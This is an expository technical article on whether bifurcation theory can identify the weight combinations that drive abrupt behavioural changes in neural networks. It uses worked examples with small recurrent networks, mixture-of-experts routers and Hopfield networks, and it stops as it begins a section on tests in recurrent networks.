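# Can bifurcation theory identify the parameters that steer abrupt behavioural change in trained models?

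## State variables, control parameters and normal forms

Bifurcation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how a smooth change in a system's settings can abruptly change its behaviour. Scientists have long applied it to buckling springs, predator and prey populations and ocean circulation, and more recently to neural networks, partly to explain why a trained model's behaviour sometimes changes suddenly after a small change in its weights.

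The weights are the adjustable numbers in a network, often billions of them. When the network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, and from these an output. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent does this in many small steps, each of which shifts every weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss.

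Suppose a model loses an ability after a few more training steps. An engineer would like to know which combination of small weight changes was responsible, so that they can undo it or avoid it in future. Comparing the weights one by one helps little, because nearly all of them changed slightly. In systems that satisfy the assumptions of bifurcation theory, a single combination of parameters determines which side of the threshold the system is on near an abrupt change of the most common type. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network is such a system, and part of the disagreement is about which quantities in a network play which role in the theory.

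### States, controls and stability

*Introduction to bifurcation theory* (Crawford, 1991) starts from an equation of the form x′ = V(μ, x), where x′ is the rate at which x changes. The numbers in x are the state variables, which evolve according to this equation. The number μ is a control parameter, which someone outside the system holds fixed or changes slowly. Its value affects how x evolves.

The Transmitter's *The missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* describes a brain circuit whose state is the firing rate of a group of neurons and whose control parameter is the strength of the excitatory connections among them. Below a threshold strength, the circuit has only a quiet resting state. Above it, sustained high activity is also possible, and a brief input can switch the circuit from one state to the other. At a second, higher threshold, the resting state stops being stable.

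A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a value of x at which V is zero, so the state stays where it is. It is stable if the state returns after a small push. To test this, we compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of V with respect to x at the fixed point. Their real parts are the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink, so the fixed point is stable if all of them are negative.

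A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's long-run behaviour as the control μ passes a critical value. Fixed points may appear, vanish or change stability, or an oscillation may start. The implicit function theorem implies that a fixed point with no zero eigenvalue survives a small change in μ and shifts only slightly. If no eigenvalue has a zero real part, the Hartman–Grobman theorem implies that the motion nearby is qualitatively the same as in the linear approximation. A local bifurcation of a fixed point therefore requires an eigenvalue to reach the imaginary axis. When only one control varies, typically either one real eigenvalue reaches zero or a complex pair reaches the axis.

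### The standard equations

In the case of one real eigenvalue, displacements at the critical value decay quickly in every direction except one, where the decay rate has fallen to zero. After a short time, the only motion left is along a curve through the fixed point. Centre-manifold reduction finds this curve and the one-variable equation that holds on it, however many variables the original system has.

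What can the one-variable equation look like? Expand it in powers of x and μ around the critical point. The constant term is zero because the point is an equilibrium, and the term in x is zero because the eigenvalue is. The largest terms left are one proportional to μ and one proportional to x². If neither coefficient happens to vanish, rescaling the variables (and choosing signs) gives

x′ = μ − x².

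This is the saddle-node, or fold, bifurcation. The equation is a normal form, the simplest equation to which every bifurcation of a given type reduces near its onset after a change of coordinates. For positive μ there is a stable fixed point at √μ and an unstable one at −√μ. As μ falls to zero, they approach each other, merge and disappear. Below zero there is no fixed point nearby, and the state moves away until it reaches another attractor, which may be far away. An observer sees this departure as a sudden change. The normal form describes only the neighbourhood of the point where the old state was lost, so it does not determine where the state ends up.

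Two other forms appear when the system has extra structure. If a fixed point at x = 0 exists for every value of μ, the usual result is the transcritical bifurcation, x′ = μx − x². Its fixed points at 0 and μ cross at μ = 0 and exchange stability. If the system is also symmetric under swapping x for −x, the x² term must vanish, which leaves the pitchfork bifurcation, x′ = μx − x³. Here the stable state at zero becomes unstable as μ turns positive, and two new stable states branch off at ±√μ.

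That pitchfork is supercritical and involves no jump. The new states start at zero and grow steeply but continuously, so at μ = 0.01 the state has moved by 0.1. The subcritical pitchfork, x′ = μx + x³, has no stable state nearby once μ is positive, so the state has to move away from zero. A bifurcation therefore need not produce an abrupt change. Kuehn (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, classifies the standard forms by whether a state that has been following a stable branch departs from it rapidly at the bifurcation. The fold, the subcritical pitchfork and the transcritical form all meet this criterion, but the supercritical pitchfork does not. The transcritical form qualifies because a small push to the unstable side at the critical point carries the state away.

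A Hopf bifurcation, the onset of oscillation, occurs when a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis. It needs two state variables, and the number of fixed points does not change.

Neural networks compute in discrete steps, so the next state is a function of the present one. A fixed point is stable when every eigenvalue, usually called a multiplier in this setting, has magnitude below one. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) lists five normal forms for discrete-time systems. The saddle-node becomes "next x = x + μ − x²", and the transcritical and pitchfork forms change in the same way. The flip occurs when a multiplier reaches −1 and the state begins to alternate between two values. It has no counterpart among equilibria in continuous time. The Neimark–Sacker bifurcation is the discrete-time counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation.

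### Codimension

The codimension of a bifurcation is the number of independent control parameters that one must tune to reach it. According to Crawford, a codimension-one bifurcation survives a small perturbation of a system with one parameter, while a codimension-two bifurcation survives only if the system has at least two parameters. Kuehn notes that the fold is the only codimension-one bifurcation of a single variable that occurs without special assumptions. The transcritical bifurcation has codimension one only among systems that keep a fixed point as the parameter varies, and the pitchfork only among systems that keep the symmetry.

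Suppose a system has n state variables and its control parameters are P weights. A fixed point satisfies n equations, and a fixed point at a fold must also satisfy one more, which sets an eigenvalue to zero. That makes n + 1 equations in n + P unknowns, so the weight settings at a fold form a surface of dimension P − 1, one fewer than the whole weight space. With two weights, this surface is a curve in the plane.

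A surface of codimension one has two sides, at least locally, so a path through weight space can cross it without anyone intending it to. Points of codimension two form a set of dimension P − 2, where P is the number of weights. A path ordinarily misses such a set, much as two lines drawn at random in a room do not meet.

The geometry also explains why one might hope that a single combination of weights is responsible for an abrupt change. At a point on the fold surface, there are P − 1 independent directions along the surface, and moving the weights along it keeps the system at its threshold. Only movement across the surface has a first-order effect on which side the system is on. The critical parameter μ is a function of the weights that is zero on the surface and changes sign across it. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the critical direction.

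### The cusp

Most of what people mean by a tipping point is already present in an equation with one state variable and two controls:

x′ = μx − x³ + ε.

The equation is the normal form of the cusp, a bifurcation of codimension two, and becomes the pitchfork when ε = 0. *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) gives the conditions under which a larger system reduces to a cubic of this kind. One eigenvalue and the coefficient of x² must both be zero, so there are two conditions to tune. The coefficient of x³ must be nonzero, and the two controls must be able to shift the constant and linear terms independently. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) checks such conditions numerically for a language model in a feedback loop.

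Fixed points of the cusp equation satisfy ε = x³ − μx. A fold requires in addition that the derivative of the right-hand side be zero, so μ = 3x². Substituting this into the equation for ε gives ε = −2x³, and eliminating x gives the fold curve

4μ³ = 27ε².

With μ on the horizontal axis and ε on the vertical, the curve has two branches that meet in a sharp point at the origin and open to the right. The system has three fixed points in the wedge between the branches, the outer two stable and the middle one unstable. Outside the wedge it has only one, which is stable.

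When μ = 3, the edges of the wedge are at ε = −2 and ε = 2. If ε starts at −3, where the only fixed point is near x = −2.1, and rises slowly, the state increases to −1.73 at ε = 0 and to −1 at ε = 2. There the fixed point it has been following merges with the unstable one and vanishes, and the state jumps to x = 2. If ε then falls slowly, the state follows the upper branch down to x = 1 at ε = −2, where it drops to x = −2. At ε = 1, the state is −1.53 on the way up and 1.88 on the way down. This is hysteresis, in which the system jumps forward at one control value and back at another, so its state depends on its history.

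Hysteresis makes a change hard to undo. Reversing the last small step in the control parameter does not restore the old behaviour, and doing so may take a much larger reversal. The subcritical pitchfork behaves similarly when a further term limits its growth. *Bifurcation Family Explorer* works through the example x′ = rx + x³ − x⁵, in which the state jumps up when r reaches 0 and returns only when r has fallen to −1/4.

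In the cusp, μ determines whether changing ε can produce a jump. When μ is negative, no value of ε does. For example, at μ = −3, raising ε from −3 to 3 moves the state smoothly from −0.82 to 0.82. *Threshold Networks* (2026) accordingly treats the cusp as the border between gradual, reversible responses and abrupt, hysteretic ones. The state can even move from the lower branch to the upper one without a jump if μ is reduced below zero, ε is raised, and μ is then restored. An engineer would need access to both controls to do this, because raising ε alone while μ is positive takes the state over the fold.

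The constant ε also shows what happens to a pitchfork when its symmetry is not quite exact. Hold ε at 0.25 and raise μ from a negative value. Where the symmetric system would have split at μ = 0, the state now drifts steadily along the positive branch and nothing abrupt occurs. Separately, at μ = 0.75, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear together near x = −0.5, in an ordinary fold. The pitchfork has come apart into one continuous branch and one fold. An unfolding is a family of perturbations that shows all the ways a degenerate point can break up, and the two-parameter family with μ and ε is the unfolding of the point where the equation is just x′ = −x³. (If one insists on drawing diagrams against μ alone, there are more possibilities. Crawford counts four ways for a perturbed pitchfork to look, some of them with hysteresis, and getting all four takes an x² term as well.)

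Perfect symmetry is rare outside textbooks, so in practice one should expect folds, sometimes arranged in the pattern of a broken pitchfork.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, derives the cusp for a component of some large language models. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several subnetworks, the experts, and a router that sends each input to only a few of them. Routers sometimes settle into using one expert for almost everything. In Kiselev's two-expert model the router keeps a score for each expert and tends to choose the one with the higher score. Each choice raises the chosen expert's score, while all scores decay. The state is the difference y between the scores, and on average it obeys

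y′ = a tanh(y/2T) − γy + h.

Here a is the strength of the reinforcement, T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, γ is the rate of decay, and h is an asymmetry that comes from the data or the architecture. Near even routing the equation reduces to the cusp, with μ = a/(2T) − γ and ε = h. The parameter μ combines three settings, and stronger reinforcement, lower temperature and slower forgetting all increase it. For h = 0, the balanced state loses stability exactly when a = 2γT. This is the kind of answer the engineer wanted, although the parameters are settings of the router's adaptation, not weights.

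The example also shows that a normal form is less accurate further from the threshold. With γ and T both equal to 1, the threshold is at a = 2. Slightly beyond it, at a = 2.2, the exact equation has two stable states when h is within about 0.041 of zero, and the cubic approximation gives a limit of 0.040. At a = 4, the exact limit is 1.07 and the approximation gives 0.94. Kiselev's model is also a drastic simplification, and Kiselev thinks a rigorous analysis of realistic mixture-of-experts training is unlikely to be tractable.

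### Thom's classification

Unlike many systems, Kiselev's equation has a right-hand side that is minus the slope of a potential, a function that the state moves downhill on. For the cusp equation, the potential is x⁴/4 − μx²/2 − εx. Inside the wedge it has two valleys with a ridge between them, and at a fold one valley flattens out and disappears. When a system has a potential, a bifurcation of fixed points happens at a degenerate critical point, where the slope is zero and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a zero eigenvalue.

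The mathematician René Thom's classification of these points is the core of catastrophe theory. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Thom catastrophes*, a typical family of potentials with four control parameters behaves near such a point like one of seven standard families, up to sign and a smooth change of variables. With fewer control parameters, only the earlier families on the list occur.

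| Name | Degenerate point | Controls | Essential state variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | x³ | 1 | 1 |
| Cusp | x⁴ | 2 | 1 |
| Swallowtail | x⁵ | 3 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | x³ + xy² | 3 | 2 |
| Elliptic umbilic | x³ − xy² | 3 | 2 |
| Butterfly | x⁶ | 4 | 1 |
| Parabolic umbilic | x⁴ + xy² | 4 | 2 |

The last column is surprising because the original potential may have any finite number of state variables. Hertzsch (2025), in *Catastrophe Theory*, explains why so few remain in the normal form. After a change of coordinates, directions in which the Hessian has a non-zero eigenvalue contribute only squared terms, which can be left out. Only the directions with a zero eigenvalue remain. If there are c of them, all c(c + 1)/2 second derivatives among them must vanish, and each is a separate condition. For c = 3 that is six conditions, more than four control parameters can typically meet.

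The classification is a strong result about potentials that have already been written down, but it does not identify which measured quantities are state variables and which are control parameters. *Morphologies of caustics studied by catastrophe charged-particle optics* (2025), a study of electron-optical patterns, describes choosing these two sets of variables and the potential-like function that links them as the first task, to be completed before the theory applies. Matching a transition to one of the classified forms also does not establish its mechanism. *Phase-Topology Classification of Memristor Hysteresis Loops via Self-Crossings* (2026) makes this point about the cusp, which distinguishes smooth paths from jumps but does not show how a transition unfolds in time or what drives it.

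When the choice of variables is clear, the method can be impressively specific. Ribes Metidieri, Bonga and colleagues (2026), in *Universality in the Transition from Inspiral to Plunge for Extreme-Mass-Ratio-Inspirals*, apply it to a small body that spirals towards a rotating black hole and at some point plunges in. The state is the body's distance from the hole. For orbits in the equatorial plane the controls are the energy E and the angular momentum L, with the hole's mass M and spin a as constants. A change of coordinates turns the potential into the fold, and the body's last stable orbit disappears when

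(L² + a²(1 − E²))² = 12M²(L − aE)².

The type of transition depends only on this combination of energy and angular momentum. The physicists could find the combination because general relativity gives the potential in closed form and nobody disputes what the state is.

### Two ways to assign the roles in a neural network

For a neural network the roles are less obvious, and there are two natural ways to assign them.

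While a network runs, its activations change but its weights stay fixed. This is clearest in a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every time step. Hazelden and Shea-Brown write its dynamics as h_{t+1} = f(h_t, θ), with activations h as the state and weights θ as the parameters. Near a codimension-one bifurcation, they replace the P weights with one critical parameter μ, which is zero at the bifurcation, and P − 1 other coordinates that do not control it. In this formulation, gradient descent is external to the dynamics and changes the control parameters. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) points out that a single trained network with frozen weights has no bifurcations. Bifurcations are a property of the family of networks produced by varying the weights.

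During training, a network's weights evolve by gradient descent, so the weights are the state and the loss is the potential. The control parameters are set from outside and include the data, the learning rate and the strength of any penalty on large weights. *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) uses this assignment to study a loss that depends on an outside parameter λ. At a critical value of λ, the Hessian acquires one direction of zero curvature in weight space. Solving for all the other directions first leaves a single equation in one unknown, the distance moved along the flat direction.

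Both assignments single out a direction in weight space, but the two directions have different meanings. When the weights are controls, moving them along the direction changes the network's behaviour. When the weights are the state, the direction shows how they will move if the control parameter λ changes, so λ is the quantity to adjust. The two kinds of bifurcation also need not coincide. Training can move the weights smoothly across a surface where the running network loses a fixed point, without any bifurcation in the training dynamics.

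The assignments can hold at the same time if the speeds differ enough, with activations settling fast, weights drifting slowly and training settings changing more slowly still. Kuehn defines critical transitions using this separation of speeds, treating slow variables as parameters in the limit where they barely move. The separation may fail during learning. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* notes that weights and activations change together, and that no ready-made single parameter measures how far learning has progressed.

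There are three possible positions on whether bifurcation theory can identify the parameters that steer abrupt behavioural change. The first is that the weights are the control parameters and the theory can find the critical direction among them. The second is that the weights are state variables and the control parameters are the data and training settings, so it is a mistake to search for the steering parameters among the weights. The third, sceptical position is that the theory mostly provides new terms for jumps that people had already observed, as critics said of catastrophe theory in the 1970s.

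## How a bifurcation singles out a direction in weight space

The first position is the most useful to engineers because it lets them calculate which weights are responsible, and for a small recurrent network the calculation fits on a page.

Consider neurons whose activations h follow

h_{t+1} = tanh(W h_t + b).

The entry W_ij of W is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and b is a list of constant inputs called biases. The function tanh is S-shaped and keeps every activation between −1 and 1. When b = 0, the silent state h = 0 is a fixed point. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so small activations follow h_{t+1} = W h_t, and the multipliers of the silent state are the eigenvalues of W. Suppose the largest eigenvalue, λ, is real and rises towards 1, where the silent state loses its stability. The critical parameter is then μ = λ − 1, and the critical direction is the gradient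 of λ with respect to the weights.

### The gradient of the critical eigenvalue

The eigenvalue has a right eigenvector v, with Wv = λv, and a left eigenvector u, with uᵀW = λuᵀ. The vector v is the pattern of activity that fades most slowly. Each entry of u measures how much a small push to the corresponding neuron adds to that pattern.

Now change W by a small amount dW. Both λ and v shift, and to first order

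dW v + W dv = dλ v + λ dv.

Multiply from the left by uᵀ. Since uᵀW = λuᵀ, the two terms that contain dv cancel, which leaves uᵀ dW v = dλ uᵀv. The sensitivity of λ to all the weights at once is therefore

∂λ/∂W = u vᵀ/(uᵀv),

or, for a single weight, u_i v_j/(uᵀv). A connection matters in proportion to how active its sending neuron is in the critical pattern, multiplied by how much its receiving neuron feeds that pattern.

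The result is old, and *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)* (2020) presents it as well known. Ecologists use it to find which birth and survival rates most affect a population's growth, as in *Non-linear effects on the population performance of Bighead Carp*. It is also used in training. The method in *Eigenvalue Normalized Recurrent Neural Networks for Short Term Memory* (2019) divides the recurrent weights by the size of their largest eigenvalue, so every training step needs that eigenvalue's derivative. Finding u and v takes little compute even for a large matrix, because repeatedly multiplying a vector by W, or by its transpose, usually converges to them.

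The eigenvalue must be simple, meaning that no other eigenvalue coincides with it. Where two eigenvalues merge, uᵀv can fall to zero, which makes the sensitivity infinite.

### Two neurons

Take

W = [[0.8, 0.4], [0.1, 0.8]].

Its eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.6, so this network is exactly at the threshold. The eigenvectors for λ = 1 are v = (2, 1) and u = (1, 2), with uᵀv = 4, and the gradient is

∂λ/∂W = [[0.5, 0.25], [1.0, 0.5]].

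Changing the smallest weight, the 0.1 from neuron 1 to neuron 2, has the largest effect, so selecting the largest weights would have been a mistake. Neuron 1 is twice as active as neuron 2 in the critical pattern, and a push to neuron 2 has twice the effect of an equal push to neuron 1, because neuron 2's output returns to neuron 1 through the larger weight of 0.4.

We can check the formula by raising that weight to 0.11. It predicts λ = 1.01, and the exact value is 0.8 + √(0.4 × 0.11) = 1.0098. The silent state is now unstable, and the activations settle at about (0.211, 0.114) or at the negatives of these values. This is a supercritical pitchfork, so the activations do not jump, but a change of 0.01 in one weight has moved one of them by 0.21.

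### Biases as the second control

The size of the new activity comes from a reduced equation. Near the threshold the activations lie close to the critical pattern, so write h ≈ av with a single unknown a, and replace tanh z by z − z³/3. Multiplying the fixed-point condition from the left by uᵀ gives

4a = 4λa + (b₁ + 2b₂) − (1/3)(1 × 2³ + 2 × 1³)a³.

Divide by 4 and collect terms:

μa − 0.833a³ + (b₁ + 2b₂)/4 = 0.

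Kuznetsov's slides, *Progress on fold-flip and other codim-2 bifurcations of fixed points*, contain a general formula for the cubic coefficient at a cusp. The formula includes a correction for quadratic terms, but this correction is zero here because tanh has no quadratic term at zero, and the formula also gives −5/6.

This is the cusp equation, apart from the scale of a, with ε = (b₁ + 2b₂)/4 as the second control. Close to the threshold, the network's six parameters affect its resting states almost entirely through two combinations, μ and ε. For instance, raising b₁ by 0.02 and lowering b₂ by 0.01 has no first-order effect on the resting states.

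Changing a bias can make the network jump. With the small weight at 0.11 and b₁ at zero, the two folds are at b₂ = ±0.00081 in the reduced equation and ±0.00083 in the full network. If the network is in its negative state and b₂ rises past the upper value, neuron 1 goes from about −0.12 to about 0.24. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) divides the parameters similarly, treating bifurcations as surfaces in the space of the neurons' net inputs, whose shape W determines.

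The critical direction at a fold differs from the one at the pitchfork. Dobson (1993), in *Computing a Closest Bifurcation Instability in Multidimensional Parameter Space*, gives the general rule. The fixed-point condition is F(h, θ) = 0, where θ stands for all the parameters. A small move along the fold surface satisfies F_h dh + F_θ dθ = 0, where subscripts denote derivatives. At the fold, F_h has a left eigenvector u with eigenvalue zero. Multiplying the equation by uᵀ therefore removes the first term and leaves uᵀF_θ dθ = 0 for every small move along the surface, so the vector uᵀF_θ is perpendicular to the surface.

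For the tanh network, this gives a sensitivity of u_i(1 − h_i²) to bias i, and the same quantity times h_j to the weight from neuron j to neuron i. At the fold in the example, h₁ is −0.124, so a unit change in b₂ has eight times the effect of a unit change in W₂₁, in the opposite direction. Raising W₂₁ destabilised the silent state, but here it makes the existing negative state harder to dislodge. A critical direction applies only at one point on one bifurcation surface, so an engineer must recompute it for another state of the same network.

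The silent state is also convenient because its position is known in advance, whereas locating a fixed point generally requires a numerical search. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* stresses that a network's attractors cannot be calculated analytically from its weights because the network is nonlinear.

Larger systems with a known starting state do exist, however. Schimmenti and Ciarchi (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks*, study memory networks whose update is mathematically equivalent to attention, the operation by which transformer language models combine information from different positions in a text. The network stores K patterns, which play the part of weights, and a parameter β sets how sharply it favours the patterns closest to its current state. At low β it settles on an even mixture of all the patterns.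 If the patterns average to zero, this mixture loses stability at

β_c = K/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between patterns. However many numbers the patterns contain, they affect this threshold through one eigenvalue. In the simplest case, two opposite patterns of squared length r², the threshold is β_c = 1/r², so lengthening both patterns by 10% lowers it by 17%.

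The type of bifurcation depends on the data, and a pitchfork again requires symmetry. Schimmenti and Ciarchi caution that their expansion covers only states connected continuously to the one losing stability. It does not rule out a jump between separate branches, and the critical eigenvector may not give the relevant direction in weight space for such a jump.

### What counts as a small change

Calling the weight of 0.1 the strongest lever assumes that adding 0.01 to one weight is as large a change as adding 0.01 to another. For that weight it is a tenth of the value, and for a weight of 0.8 it is an eightieth. The alternative is to compare proportional changes, using (W_ij/λ) ∂λ/∂W_ij, which ecologists call elasticity. The ranking then changes:

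| Weight | Value | Sensitivity | λ after adding 0.01 | Elasticity | λ after adding 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁₁ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0051 | 0.4 | 1.0440 |
| W₁₂ | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.0025 | 0.1 | 1.0098 |
| W₂₁ | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0098 | 0.1 | 1.0098 |
| W₂₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0051 | 0.4 | 1.0440 |

The entry that previously had the strongest effect now ties for the weakest. Elasticities always sum to 1, because raising every entry of the matrix by 1% raises λ by 1%. *Demographic compensation occurs in populations of Quercus oleoides* uses this property to compare stages in the life of a tree.

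Link and Doherty (2002) argue in *Scaling in sensitivity analysis* that measuring change proportionally also leads to inconsistencies. A survival rate of 0.9 and a death rate of 0.1 describe the same animals, but a 1% change in the survival rate is a 9% change in the death rate. In neural networks, there is a further problem because a proportional change never moves a weight of zero or changes a weight's sign.

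Which weight has the most influence depends even on the choice of units. If neuron 2's activation is recorded on a scale that doubles every reading, the matrix near the silent state becomes [[0.8, 0.2], [0.2, 0.8]]. The eigenvalues are still 1.0 and 0.6, but all four sensitivities are now 0.5, so no weight has more influence than the others.

A list of partial derivatives gives a steepest direction only after someone chooses a metric, a rule for the length of a small step. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, call this the "wicked-map problem". A mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours will plan a different route if the map is sheared. If a matrix G defines squared length, the steepest direction is G⁻¹ times the partial derivatives. Ordinary gradient descent uses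 the identity matrix for G (*Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, 2013).

For proportional distance, the diagonal entries of G are 1/W_ij², and the steepest direction in the example is [[0.32, 0.04], [0.01, 0.32]]. This direction is 53° from the ordinary gradient, and moving along it barely changes the smallest weight.

The surface where the behaviour changes requires no metric. For two neurons with positive connections and with W₁₁ and W₂₂ below 1, its exact equation is

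(1 − W₁₁)(1 − W₂₂) = W₁₂W₂₁.

With W₂₁ = 0.09 and the other weights as before, the network is just short of the surface. It reaches the surface if W₂₁ rises by 0.01, if W₁₁ or W₂₂ rises by 0.02, or if W₁₂ rises by 0.044. Countless combined changes also reach it, and any path that crosses it destabilises the silent state. None of these routes is the only steering direction. Changes can also cancel each other. From a point on the surface, raising W₁₁ from 0.80 to 0.82 while lowering W₂₁ from 0.10 to 0.09 leaves λ at exactly 1.

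This matters less for the engineer's original question, because explaining a change that has already happened requires only the partial derivatives. The shift in μ is approximately the sum of each partial derivative times the change in that weight. If a training step, starting from the threshold, raised W₁₁ by 0.03 and lowered W₂₁ by 0.01, the contributions would be 0.015 and −0.010, so the first change pushed the network over the threshold and the second partly offset it. Rescaling the weights alters the partial derivatives and the weight changes by reciprocal factors, so their products stay the same. The engineer does need a metric to find the *smallest* change that would prevent or undo the transition.

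Electrical engineers have worked on that version of the question for decades, because a power grid can lose its operating state at a fold and black out. Dobson's example has one generator and one load. The load draws real power P, which does useful work, and reactive power Q, which passes back and forth without doing any. Eliminating the voltage from the equations gives the fold curve P² + 4Q = 4. To find the point on the curve nearest to the operating point (0.5, 0.3), Dobson chooses a direction, locates the fold along it, and takes the perpendicular to the curve there as the next direction. Six rounds lead to (0.703, 0.877), which is 0.611 from the operating point. The best direction for moving away from the fold is opposite to the perpendicular at that point.

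"Nearest" here means Euclidean distance in P and Q, which have comparable units. Dobson mentions earlier work that mixed load powers with voltages and minimised a non-Euclidean distance. Dobson's later chapter in *Distance to Bifurcation in Multidimensional Parameter Space* describes the approach as practical in high-dimensional parameter spaces, with applications to satellites, hydraulics and chemical processes. A large number of parameters therefore does not by itself rule out the approach.

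The right metric for a trained network depends on the engineer's purpose. If the aim is to disturb the model's other abilities as little as possible, a step's length should reflect how much it changes the model's outputs, which is roughly what the Fisher information matrix measures. If the aim is to predict what plain gradient descent will do next, the metric should be Euclidean, because that is the metric under which its steps are steepest. For the brain, the metric has to be found by experiment. *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023) proves that, when synapses change relatively little, their total changes follow a bell curve in a transformed space defined by the metric, so measuring those changes could reveal which metric applies.

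### How one channel comes to dominate training

Hazelden and Shea-Brown prove a theorem about gradient descent. It connects the eigenvalue formula, which concerns a network at rest, with training, which compares whole sequences of activations with desired ones.

Run a network of N neurons from B different starting states for T time steps each, and collect the resulting B × T × N activations in one array h. The parameter-to-state Jacobian, D_θh, is the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to all P weights. Training first computes how the loss L depends on the activations, ∇_hL, and then converts this into a change of weights,

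δθ = −(D_θh)ᵀ∇_hL,

up to the learning rate. Every error signal therefore passes through the Jacobian on its way to the weights. If the Jacobian responds strongly in one direction and weakly in all others, so does learning.

The argument uses the split of the weights into the critical parameter μ and P − 1 other coordinates, R. The chain rule divides the Jacobian accordingly:

D_θh = D_μh D_θμ + D_Rh D_θR.

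Centre-manifold reduction then describes the activations as

h = h̄ + α(μ) ⊗ v + ε.

Here h̄ is the fixed point and v is the critical pattern across neurons, scaled to length one. The time course α of the slow variable comes from the normal form. The symbol ⊗ means that each value of α multiplies the whole pattern v, and ε is everything left over (unrelated to the bias term ε of the cusp). Keeping only the critical part gives

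D_θh ≈ (d_μα ⊗ v) D_θμ.

Reading from the right, D_θμ is a row of P sensitivities that turns any change of weights into a single number, the change in μ. The derivative d_μα converts that number into a change in the time course of the slow variable, and v distributes the change over the neurons. In the two-neuron example, D_θμ at the pitchfork is the gradient [[0.5, 0.25], [1.0, 0.5]], with zeros for the biases. The approximate Jacobian has rank one, so every possible change of weights alters the activations in the same pattern and only the amount differs. (For a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, where a complex pair of multipliers is critical, the rank is two.)

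The approximation is useful only if the discarded part is small by comparison, which depends on how sensitivity accumulates over time. If the normal form is α_{t+1} = g(α_t, μ), the sensitivity s_t = d_μα_t follows

s_{t+1} = (∂g/∂α) s_t + ∂g/∂μ.

At each step, the network multiplies the existing sensitivity by ∂g/∂α and adds a new contribution. Away from the bifurcation, this factor has magnitude below one, so earlier contributions shrink with each step, but at the bifurcation it equals one, so they keep their full size.

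The linear case α_{t+1} = (1 + μ)α_t shows the difference. At μ = 0, the sensitivity after t steps is tα₀, where α₀ is the starting value. The overall sensitivity over T steps is the square root of the sum of the squares, which grows in proportion to T^(3/2). It is 573 times α₀ for T = 100 and about eight times that for T = 400. If the multiplier is 0.9 instead of 1, the overall sensitivity never exceeds 16.3 times α₀, however long the run.

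Hazelden and Shea-Brown give T^(3/2) as the order of growth at a real multiplier of +1, and note that nonlinear terms limit the growth once the state moves onto a stable branch. These terms can also limit growth at the threshold. In the full pitchfork form at μ = 0, the cubic term pulls α slowly towards zero, and once t is much larger than 1/α₀² the sensitivity grows only like √t, so the total grows in proportion to T. In the fold, the sensitivity approaches t/3 for states that start on the stable side, so the total still grows like T^(3/2). The amplification is thus most robust in the fold, which needs no special symmetry.

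The theorem bounds the relative error of the rank-one approximation by three terms:

error ≤ η + M_μ/‖d_μα‖ + M_R/(m‖d_μα‖).

The first, η, bounds how much the leftover ε changes when the slow variable does. Near the bifurcation, η shrinks to zero because the slow motion follows a curve that is tangent to v there. M_μ bounds the direct effect of μ on ε. M_R bounds how much the weight combinations that leave μ unchanged affect the activations, and m is a lower bound on how strongly the weights affect μ. The second and third terms have the amplified sensitivity in the denominator, so they shrink as it grows.

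As an illustration with invented constants, let η = 0.02, M_μ = 5 and M_R = 20, and take m = 1.25, the length of the gradient in the two-neuron example. A sensitivity of 16 gives a bound of 1.33, which is too large to guarantee anything. Raising the sensitivity to 573 lowers the bound to 0.057, so the single channel accounts for nearly all of the Jacobian.

The theorem's most important assumption is that M_R stays bounded while d_μα grows. A second bifurcation nearby would violate it, because another combination of weights would then also have amplified effects. Hazelden and Shea-Brown list cases where the assumptions may fail, including closely spaced bifurcations, strong coupling between the slow and fast directions, and changes driven by inputs.

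### Which subtasks improve and which get worse

When the approximation holds, it also implies something about abilities that a network gains or loses during training. Let the total loss be a sum of subtask losses L_m, and write φ = d_μα ⊗ v for the amplified pattern of change in the activations. The alignment of subtask m with this pattern is

a_m = ⟨∇_hL_m, φ⟩,

the rate at which its loss would rise if the activations moved along φ. Let a be the sum of all the a_m, and c the squared length of the gradient of μ. Substituting the rank-one Jacobian into the gradient-descent step shows that the activations move at the rate −caφ, so each subtask's loss changes at the rate

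dL_m/ds ≈ −c a_m a,

where s is training time. A subtask improves if its alignment has the same sign as the total and worsens if the signs differ. If its alignment is zero, the amplified channel leaves it alone. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call the effect "tunnel vision".

Suppose two subtasks have alignments 3 and −1, so that a = 2. The first loss falls at the rate 6c and the second rises at 2c. The total therefore falls at 4c, and an engineer who watched only the total would see rapid progress while the network got worse at the second subtask. In general, the total changes at the rate −ca², which is never positive.

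No positive weighting of the two subtasks in the loss improves both through the amplified channel, because their alignments have opposite signs. If the second subtask's weight more than triples, the total alignment changes sign, and the second subtask improves while the first gets worse. If the weight exactly triples, the contributions cancel and neither subtask learns through this channel. Both can improve together only through the residual directions, where the same error produces a much smaller change.

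## Tests in recurrent networks

A recurrent network has a state that evolves under fixed weights, unlike a transformer reading a text in one pass. Bifurcation theory should therefore work for recurrent networks if it works for any trained model. The cleanest way to check is to build a bifurcation into the network.

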